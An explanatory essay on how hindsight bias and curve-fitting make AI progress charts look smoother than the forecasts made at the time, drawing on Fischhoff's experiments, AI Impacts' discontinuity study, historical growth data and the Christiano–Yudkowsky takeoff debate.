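# Hindsight bias in the history of AI progress

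## How a progress chart can look smoother than the forecasts

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to judge the outcome more foreseeable than it was, or to misremember what they had expected. Psychologists have documented it in elections, medical diagnoses, lawsuits and sport. It also matters for reading the history of artificial intelligence. A typical chart of AI progress plots a measure such as an error rate, a chess rating or the score on a standard test (a benchmark) against the year. The points often lie close to a steady line, but the predictions people made beforehand disagreed with one another, and many were badly wrong.

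There may have been a regularity all along that people failed to use, or much of the line's steadiness may come from its having been drawn afterwards. Both can be true, in proportions that vary from chart to chart.

People use smooth charts of past progress as evidence that they can extrapolate the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of a long debate, gives an example. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the economy gradually, partly because technologies usually develop that way; even British economic output across the Industrial Revolution follows a smooth exponential curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, answers that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once someone knows which metric to graph, without looking gradual to the people living through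 it. If Christiano is right, weaker systems will come before the dangerous ones, and researchers and governments will have time to test them and react. On Yudkowsky's view, the safety work has to be ready before the dangerous systems arrive. They disagree about much besides charts, but Christiano's case depends a good deal on smooth historical curves.

A 2023 post from Planned Obsolescence, a publication about AI, concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts, and urged them to register their forecasts for the next two years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern over more than a decade.

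### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias as part of his doctoral work and published them in 1975. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003) is still the best place to see what the bias is. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. The passages covered the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy patients. The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes listed below the passage.

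Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each passage into five groups. The Before group got only the passage. Each of the four After groups also got a sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of the four sentences were false.

In the English-language version of the Gurkha war, the Before group gave a British victory a 33.8% probability, while readers who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Belief also raised the estimates for outcomes that never occurred. A Gurkha victory went from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who believed it had happened, and a stalemate with a peace settlement went from 12.3% to 27.0%. Fischhoff ran six such subexperiments with four reported outcomes in each, and the estimate rose in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points and by at least 3.6.

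This result alone does not quite establish an error, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff grants that a judge who knows of four near-identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, may properly raise the estimate of the Gurkhas' chances on learning that they also won a fifth. The second experiment rules out this defense. Fischhoff told everyone an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. If they could set the knowledge aside, their estimates should have matched the Before group's. Instead, their average estimate was higher in 13 of 16 cases, and the mean gap was 9.2 points, hardly smaller than among people who had received no such instruction.

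A third experiment most closely resembles reading a 2016 AI forecast in 2026. Students who knew an outcome guessed how other students, who did not know it, had answered. They overestimated the others' foresight in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The Gurkha passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of readers, those who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Readers who were not told the outcome rated it 4.28. Similarly, people who look back for early signs of a technology's success may dismiss the signs that pointed elsewhere as noise.

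Fischhoff also reports a study, done with Ruth Beyth, of real predictions and real memories. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips they tried to recall their own numbers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. (Yudkowsky's post *Hindsight bias*, which brought this research to many readers interested in AI, credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth as well. It belongs to Fischhoff's own paper.)

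### Three forms of the bias, and their size

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of several decades of research, separates three forms of the bias. The first is distorted memory, in which a person recalls a prediction as closer to the outcome than it was. The second is the belief that the outcome was inevitable. The third, foreseeability, is the belief that one knew or could have known what would happen. A researcher may accurately remember doubting language models in 2019 and still think, looking at a chart, that their success was inevitable.

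The forms of hindsight bias can even move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome they had learned, while their ratings of its foreseeability and inevitability fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points. So evidence that forecasters misremembered their expectations would not show that they also thought the result was obvious.

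People can still learn from results. Roese and Vohs consider it appropriate to use later knowledge in plans and new forecasts, but not to judge people who did not have it. Citing a 2026 chart to show that everyone should have known in 2020 what was coming may well be hindsight bias. Extending that chart to 2028 is not, though it may be unwise for other reasons.

Two of the experiments in their review are relevant to charts and timelines. In one, participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, and afterwards tried to recall the whole series of estimates. They got the shape of the curve about right but placed it too early, so they remembered becoming confident sooner than they had. In the other, people judged a traffic accident from either a computer animation or text with a diagram, and the animation more than doubled the bias. Roese and Vohs suspect that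 people mistake the ease of understanding a picture for the likelihood of what it shows. A line on a log scale is much plainer than an animated crash, and we can only guess whether it has a similar effect.

Two meta-analyses have estimated the size of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, used 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. If the judgments follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome rate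 it above the average rating of people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Both analyses also found larger hindsight effects than usual for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events. This suggests that the effect is below average for a subject like AI, though it may not be for people who have staked their reputation on their foresight.

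The original result has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a study by Chen and colleagues, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both added questions about depressive symptoms. Two failures do not outweigh a literature of this size, but they are a reason not to treat 10.8 points as a figure that holds for people in general.

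No published study appears to have measured hindsight bias in people's beliefs about AI progress. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests something different, whether language models' answers shift towards a true value disclosed in the prompt. A study of people's beliefs would not be hard to run, and it could follow the design of *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (2022). In that paper's first experiment, 175 participants made judgments about the pandemic. Two months later they learned the outcomes, tried to recall their answers, and rated how foreseeable and inevitable the outcomes had been. Researchers could do the same with next year's benchmark scores. Until then, anyone who attributes a particular AI researcher's confident recollections to hindsight bias is reasoning by analogy with football fans and students of the Gurkha war. The analogy is fair, but it does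 not show how large the bias is in this case.

Vague forecasts are easier to remember as correct. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Someone who called human-level Go "a distinct possibility" in 2014 can sincerely remember being right, whatever happened next.

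A contemporaneous forecast, recorded with a verifiable date before the outcome is known, guards against hindsight bias because no one has to rely on memory for what was expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) contains a recent example. It uses the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% probability that by 2030 some model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more.

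### Three causes that lie in the chart

Even a reader with a perfect memory and no hindsight bias would tend to find the finished chart smoother than the forecasts, because of how people make charts.

The measure on a progress chart may be post hoc, meaning that people chose or invented it after they knew the results it plots. People can measure progress in many ways, some of which give straighter lines than others, and a forecaster at the time could not know which measure people would later care about.

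A chart may also include backfilled points, which are values for earlier dates that someone found, estimated or measured afterwards. A vintage is a dataset or chart as it stood on a given date, before later additions and revisions. If the 2026 vintage of a chart shows a value for 2019 that researchers worked out in 2025, a forecaster in 2020 could not have extended a line through it.

The last cause is the fitted line itself, which has this effect even when the measure is old and every point was plotted on the day of its result. When someone fits a line to a finished series, the outcomes determine where the line goes. The same person is then impressed by how close the outcomes are to it. A residual is the distance between a data point and a line fitted with that point included, whereas a forecast error is the distance between an outcome and a prediction made without knowledge of it. Both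 appear on a chart as small vertical gaps, and people easily confuse them.

### Five invented scores

Roese and Vohs advise anyone looking at a persuasive visualisation to redraw it with part of the data removed and see how much it changes. Doing this one year at a time with five made-up numbers shows how the two gaps differ.

Suppose a benchmark's best scores in years 1 to 5 are 10, 12, 20, 22 and 30. The usual way to draw a trend line is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the scores. The line's slope is the sum of (year − mean year) × (score − mean score), divided by the sum of (year − mean year)². Here the slope is 50 / 10 = 5 points a year, and the line is 3.8 + 5 × year.

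Suppose a forecaster living through the series uses the same method at the end of each year to fit a line to the scores so far and predict the next one. This is a naive forecast, meaning a prediction made by a fixed simple rule with no insight into the subject. She needs two points to start, so her first forecast comes in year 2, when the scores are 10 and 12. The line has a slope of 2 and gives 14 for year 3, but the actual score is 20. Her new line has a slope of 5 and gives 24 for year 4, which is too high. The next has a slope of 4.4 and gives 27 for year 5.

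| Year | Score | Line through all five | Residual | Forecast from earlier years | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.8 | +1.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 12 | 13.8 | −1.8 | – | – |
| 3 | 20 | 18.8 | +1.2 | 14 | +6 |
| 4 | 22 | 23.8 | −1.8 | 24 | −2 |
| 5 | 30 | 28.8 | +1.2 | 27 | +3 |

Over years 3 to 5, the finished line misses by 1.4 on average, ignoring signs. The forecaster misses by 3.7, more than two and a half times as much, only because she lacked the later data. She otherwise used the same scores and method as the person who drew the chart, made no mistakes, and has no memory to distort.

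The mechanism is easiest to see in year 5, when the line pointed to 27 and the score was 30, a miss of 3. Refitting the line with the new point raises its year 5 value to 28.8 and shrinks the gap to 1.2. With five evenly spaced points, refitting always closes 60% of the last point's gap. For n points the share is (4n − 2) / (n(n + 1)), which is 83% for three points, 35% for ten and 19% for twenty. So this cause is strong in short series and weak in long ones, at least for predictions one step ahead. Forty yearly points that lie close to a line are much better evidence of a usable trend than six.

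Forecasts that reach further ahead are less accurate. In year 2, the forecaster would have extended her slope of 2 and predicted a score of 18 for year 5. She would have predicted 29 in year 3 and 27 in year 4. Plotted above year 5 on the finished chart, next to the true score of 30, the three forecasts look as if they came from people who disagreed widely, although she used the same rule for all of them.

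The example also makes forecasting look easier than it was. Its forecaster knew from the start which measure to follow and that a straight line was the right shape. Real forecasters had to guess both, often from an earlier version of the data with fewer points.

A smooth chart and scattered forecasts therefore do not by themselves prove that either the forecasters or the people who now admire the chart were biased. Honest forecasters with a sound rule would also look worse than the finished line. To learn whether the experts of the time missed something they could have used, one has to compare their errors with those of a naive forecast from the same date, which a backtest supplies. In the example, the naive forecast's error was 3.7. Experts who missed by 3 did slightly better than that, even though they look bad on the chart, while those who missed by 8 could have done better by using the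 naive rule.

The arithmetic does not explain why the forecasts described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* were repeatedly too low. The naive forecasts above missed in both directions, since the rule has no tendency to err one way when results scatter randomly around a straight trend. But in 2021 forecasters badly underestimated coming progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a follow-up contest for 2023, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, they were too low again, and AI experts were lower still. The forecasters may have expected a steady trend to slow down, or the trend may have sped up. People may also retell the surprises and forget the benchmarks on which progress disappointed.

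## The case that the trends were real and could be extended

Paul Christiano argues that progress should be steady because engineers who can make a remarkable machine this year could probably have made a slightly worse one last year, and the worse one would still have been worth having. A technology that transforms the world should therefore have weaker precursors that had already changed it somewhat. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Astral Codex Ten quotes Christiano's forecast that it will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He gives roughly a one in three chance that AI will take off faster than this forecast implies.

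The argument also depends on people trying to improve the technology. When many people are trying, someone soon takes any large, easy gain. Most of the remaining improvements are small, and a long run of them looks like a steady line. Christiano limits this claim to things people are trying to improve. Other features of a technology can change abruptly, and he uses this to answer one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so simple changes could make their descendants vastly better at both. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that never had a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but few companies overlook something so profitable. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow without such leaps.

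A field with little money in it can therefore improve suddenly. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, Christiano explained the leap in computer Go this way and estimated it at about ten years of progress. In his view, new technologies start as innovations and turn into industries. The Wright brothers had few rivals because their aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by the time aeroplanes did matter, many firms were improving them. He thought that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already an industry and was scaling up more and more predictably.

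This condition is reasonable, but it is also a convenient excuse, because after almost any jump someone can decide that the field had been short of money. The condition is useful only if someone states a figure beforehand. Christiano offers only a rough figure. He expects far fewer surprises like the one in Go if investment in AI reaches trillions of dollars.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

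Christiano also said that the known examples of continuous change were not handpicked, because people had looked at every example they could find. He was probably thinking in part of AI Impacts, a research group that spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends, which ranged from the heights of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. (Her closing summary has 38, as does the project's main page.)

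AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as a jump above the extrapolated past trend, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its worked example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts ignored discontinuities below 10 years, called those of 10 to 100 years moderate, and called anything above that large.

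The answer depends on the earlier rate of progress, which the researchers had to choose. For each data point, they looked at the curve up to then and decided whether progress had been linear or exponential, or had changed pace and needed two lines. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay outside any plausible continuation, and they acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

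They found ten events that caused large robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile and the superconductor YBCO. Five others caused moderate robust discontinuities. Another 48 departed from the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too noisy, short or sparse for the departure to mean much.

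The findings support Christiano's view less than one might expect. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and on average 14% of a trend's total progress came from large, robust discontinuities. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

His condition about effort does better. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but are not the main point of an activity, from performance measures, which come close to its purpose. A ship's size is a feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a performance measure. The group also separated products from technical quantities, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

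| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities over 10 years | Average per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Some of the ten large events fit the same pattern, because they were jumps in size or altitude, which mattered less to shipowners and generals than other goals. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile, but Germany built it to frighten Parisians, and it was a poor weapon in most other respects.

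Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Christiano, since the United States spent an enormous sum to get them. By weight, they were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, while the best earlier explosives were only about twice as powerful. AI Impacts measured this jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. Christiano likewise thinks the bomb needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars before it greatly improved destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky had already objected that someone could surely draw a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual.

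The table is suggestive at best, because it covers only six performance trends, with two discontinuities among them, and the same researchers both measured the jumps and sorted the trends into categories. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into them.

The transatlantic records support Christiano in a different way. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919 at about four times the record speed. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already do 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have flown that far. Aeroplanes' speed and range both improved gradually, but their speed didn't count towards the record until they could cross the ocean, so sixteen years of gains appeared at once. Grace sees a similar pattern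 in ballistic missiles, which must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and suggests that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump. They could have, but only if they already knew that rockets were the technology to watch.

Fifteen of the study's 38 trends also had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster should not just move the old trend line upwards after a jump, because the slope has probably changed too.

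### What selection and hindsight do to the study

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied, but it was looking for jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often trends in general jump, or to the chance that a trend in AI will. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends.

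The study may also undercount jumps. The researchers strongly preferred measures with available data, and people are more likely to keep regular records of an organised industry than of a few inventors' experiments. If Christiano is right that progress is steadiest in organised industries, this preference would hide jumps. The threshold of ten years' progress is also high for a fast-moving field. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, had a jump that large, but the contest had only two years of earlier results.

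The study is less exposed to hindsight than an ordinary progress chart in one respect. It measures a discontinuity as the distance from a new point to a line through the earlier points, so the discontinuity is a forecast error rather than a residual. This method is close to a backtest, which applies a forecasting rule at a series of past dates using only the data available at each date. But the researchers assembled the data long afterwards, and they could see what came next when they judged the shape of each trend.

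The *Great Eastern* shows how much the choice of curve matters. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. Grace noticed that the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the navy's own jumps disappear. For land speed records, a more complicated trend added discontinuities instead of removing them. AI Impacts found none of more than ten years when it compared the records with one long linear trend, but found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it split the history into several trends. A shipbuilder in 1855 would have had to pick a curve without seeing the later data. AI Impacts generally uses only linear and exponential trends, which reduces but does not eliminate the room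 for picking a flattering one.

The label "robust" also deserves some suspicion. A trend too messy to show a clear jump was too messy for anyone to extend with confidence. Discounting the jumps in the 48 weaker cases is sensible, but it doesn't make those cases evidence for Christiano.

Lost records can also create apparent jumps. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear as discontinuities of more than a thousand years each, while Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 appears as one of 10 to 25 years. AI Impacts suspects that the earlier two look so sudden only because little is known about what came before them. It is hard to say whether missing data exaggerates jumps more than well-chosen curves hide them.

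People can also misremember the study itself. One reader returned to Grace's post about two years later to review it on a discussion forum, and was surprised by how many discontinuities it reported. The reader had remembered hardly any, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception, and so had remembered progress as smoother than the study found. This is a single anecdote, and it isn't hindsight bias in the strict sense, because the reader had learned no outcome in between.

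### Economic growth before anyone measured it

Holders of this view also cite the history of economic output. In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of the world economy took, starting from the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the next ones 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, before growth slowed in the late twentieth century. Growth accelerated tremendously, he writes, "but the change was gradual". He adds that someone in 10,000 BC who noticed that the economy was doubling every 4,000 years could have estimated the date of the Industrial Revolution fairly well by predicting that it would come in a few more doublings.

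Nobody in 10,000 BC could have noticed this, and the numbers date from the twentieth century. Christiano took his from the economist Brad DeLong. When a reader questioned them, Christiano said he had not checked them much and did not know how DeLong had produced them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the same series, also without analysing it in depth.

DeLong explains his method in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of his work from 1998. He multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of output per person, for which he had figures back to 1820. Between 1820 and the Second World War, he found that an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of output per person. He used this relation to infer the earlier values from population growth, joking that "Lacking data, we can make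 data up out of thin air". He estimates that population grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, which by his formula raises output per person by only about $80 above what it would be with no growth, so for most of history his output curve is little more than a population curve.

The population figures are weak too. DeLong took them from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who argued that larger populations produce more ideas and therefore grow faster. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined the 1978 atlas that economists usually rely on and judged that its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries.

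An error in a single population estimate can reverse the trend. DeLong estimates that the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If the true figure for the year 1 was one and a half times as high, at 255 million, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed down.

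Garfinkel concluded that the data give very little support to a long, steady acceleration, and fit a single great change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well. Replying in the comments, Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and that an error of the size in the example above would undermine them. But he did not think this helped the rival view much, because the records after 1500 are better and he sees continuous acceleration in them. The main alternative is that the economy has grown at three different constant rates, with sudden changes between them. That model needs more adjustable numbers and, in his view, still fits the centuries after 1500 terribly. He argued that people take it seriously only because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden.

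Garfinkel was not persuaded. He answered that population figures for most of the world are guesswork up to 1800, and that crops brought from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, may have caused a good part of the growth after 1500. David Roodman, who has built a model of accelerating growth with random shocks, mostly sided with Christiano. But when he fitted the model to the data up to 1700, it gave a probability of only about 10% to output as high as the estimate for 1820, and he acknowledged that growth may come in episodes. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, still calls past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, but without much confidence.

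Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the early data. Economists inferred the values for growth before 1500 by applying a smooth rule to a handful of guesses, so those values can't show that growth was smooth. Given Christiano's reply, the data from more recent centuries can still count as evidence. They also matter more for AI, because researchers measured most AI results when they happened.

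### Lines drawn in advance

If past trends were real and usable, a forecaster who extends them should do better than one who expects them to bend. Christiano accepts this. He told Yudkowsky that he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any current benchmark on the assumption of gradual change, and invited him to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. (Whether a smooth score could have told anyone what the language model GPT-3 would be able to do is a separate dispute.)

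*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), also from Astral Codex Ten, collects cases where forecasters expected a trend to level off and it continued. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Solar forecasters repeatedly expected installations to level out, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released exceeded their curve. These are hand-picked examples, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often. The post also includes a counterexample, airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h and have stayed there because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster.

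The post suggests assuming by default that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the median estimate is that it will last seven more years. Under the simplest version of the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, and so about a 22% chance of ending sooner. The rule is crude, but it gives a probability that people can check against what happens.

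Christiano's position allows some trends to break. For it to hold, though, extrapolated trends must have smaller errors on average than the forecasts of people who expected the trends to bend, across measures chosen before the results were known. Jumps must also become rarer as investment in AI grows. An extrapolation that is too low because progress sped up counts against him as much as one that is too high.

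## The case that the line is drawn after the event

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks gradualists like Christiano get undeserved credit from smooth charts. After almost any event, someone can find a measure that had been moving steadily beforehand and present the event as the next point on the line. In a debate with Christiano published in late 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, he grants that a trend may continue or break in the future, but says that in hindsight people can always draw a straight line "once they know which graph to draw" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

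Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about precursors. Christiano expects a slightly worse machine to come before any remarkable one, and Yudkowsky agrees that historians will always find such a precursor. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a precursor that almost did, but this was the same reactor an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew at a fifth of the speed. In either case, someone watching for precursors would have had very little warning. Yudkowsky predicts that after any sudden leap in AI, people will "nod wisely" and list the earlier systems that foreshadowed it.

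He might be right about graphs, because someone who chooses a measure afterwards has many chances to find a straight line. Suppose a field has fifty measures of progress, each with a 5% chance of looking straight by luck. If they are independent, the chance that at least one looks straight is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Someone who had to name a single measure beforehand would have a 5% chance. Real measures tend to move together, so 92% is too high, but the advantage of choosing afterwards is still large.

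Christiano gave an example that counts against his own view. Yudkowsky asked him whether the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, had caused a jump on graphs of prediction error against model size. Christiano thought it hadn't, though he had only one good graph in mind. He added that transformers arrived before people started testing models on the tasks where transformers help a lot. A chart of progress on those tasks therefore begins after the invention and can't show whether transformers broke an earlier trend.

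Yudkowsky also claims that AI's effects will arrive suddenly. He takes the leap from chimpanzees to humans as a warning and sees no reason why an AI with 19 of the 20 crucial insights should have 95% of the final system's abilities. In the future he considers most likely, the world economy grows at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

His point about hindsight doesn't support this prediction. If people can draw a smooth chart after any history, then a smooth chart doesn't show whether the history was gradual or sudden. That removes a piece of evidence for Christiano's view without adding any for Yudkowsky's. Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus and joined in the comments, pointed out that anyone who searches afterwards will find plenty of jumps as well. AI Impacts started from a list of suspected jumps and found many.

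### Perplexity and the Penn Treebank

The most heated exchange in the comments was about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), 117 times as many as GPT-2, from the year before. Barnett posted a chart of language models' results on the Penn Treebank, with GPT-3 as the last point.

The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, best known for its *Wall Street Journal* articles from the late 1980s, that linguists annotated with grammatical structure. AI researchers also use the plain text to test how well a model predicts the next word. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the words that actually followed.

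Perplexity is calculated by averaging the base-2 logarithm of 1/p over all the words, where p is the probability the model gave each word, and raising 2 to the power of that average. If a model gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, their average is 2.5, and the perplexity is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among 5.7 equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the average logarithm, which they call the loss, or divide the total by the number of characters to get bits per character.

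Barnett thought his chart showed a discontinuity, but "not a very shocking one". He thought the field would have reached GPT-3's score in another year or two at the ordinary rate. That is far below the ten years AI Impacts required to count a jump. He guessed that people were so impressed mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing. He later withdrew the word "marketing" and said he had meant that OpenAI saw a chance to get two years ahead of everyone else by using a great deal of computing power at once.

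Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had written at length about GPT-3, was scathing. He said OpenAI's marketing had consisted of posting a paper online. In his view, GPT-3 mattered because it could do many things nobody had trained it to do, and because making models bigger still worked when most people had expected it to stop. Its Penn Treebank score, he said, had nothing to do with its importance. He also objected to treating the trend as an explanation. He argued that a long trend is a series of S-shaped curves, each of which flattens out, and that it continues only if someone finds the next one.

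He then imagined interviewing a forecaster who relies on such charts. The forecaster can extend the line as far as anyone likes, but can't say at what score a model will learn new tasks from a few examples, hack into computers, or earn enough to pay for its successor. Asked how he knows this is the right measure, he admits that people picked it out of a few thousand others after seeing that it worked. He hasn't written down any predictions and doesn't know of anyone who has.

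### Was the measure chosen afterwards?

Gwern is only partly right that people picked the measure afterwards. One reply in Yudkowsky and Christiano traces the idea behind it to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by how well they imitate human conversation. A model that predicts text perfectly would pass such a test, and a better score means a closer imitation. Gwern's own essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in 2020, provides more evidence against him. It cites a 1951 experiment in which Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. It also quotes a 2011 paper that asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing the small gap between simple statistical models and Shannon's human guessers.

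So researchers had both the measure and the reason for caring about it well before GPT-3. They mostly lacked confidence that a real model would gain general abilities as its score improved. Gwern lacked it too, and writes that the argument had always seemed to him logically impeccable but unconvincing, like a magic trick. Perplexity was an old measure when Barnett chose it in 2021, but he already knew that it had fallen as models gained abilities people valued, while a forecaster in 2015 would have had to assume that this would happen.

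Gwern's complaint that you can't tell from the score which abilities are coming is much stronger. His essay explains why with a 73-character sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal chances uses one extra bit on the pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it barely changes the average. Most text is easy to predict, so a model can acquire an ability that people care about while its score hardly moves.

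### What people had predicted before GPT-3

Some people had written predictions down beforehand. As *The Scaling Hypothesis* recounts, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* earlier in 2020. They found that a model's loss falls along a steady curve as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. GPT-3 then followed the curve well beyond the range they had tested, as they had forecast.

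Gwern uses one version of the formula, loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is the computing power used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. A tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by about 0.9. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern compares this with about 3.3 for GPT-2 and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss, but he seems to have mixed his units. His GPT-2 figure is in bits, while OpenAI's scaling formulas use natural logarithms. Converted to natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. This estimate is still rough because the two figures may come from different test texts. If anything, the correction helps his argument, since the leap in abilities came with an even smaller change in the loss.

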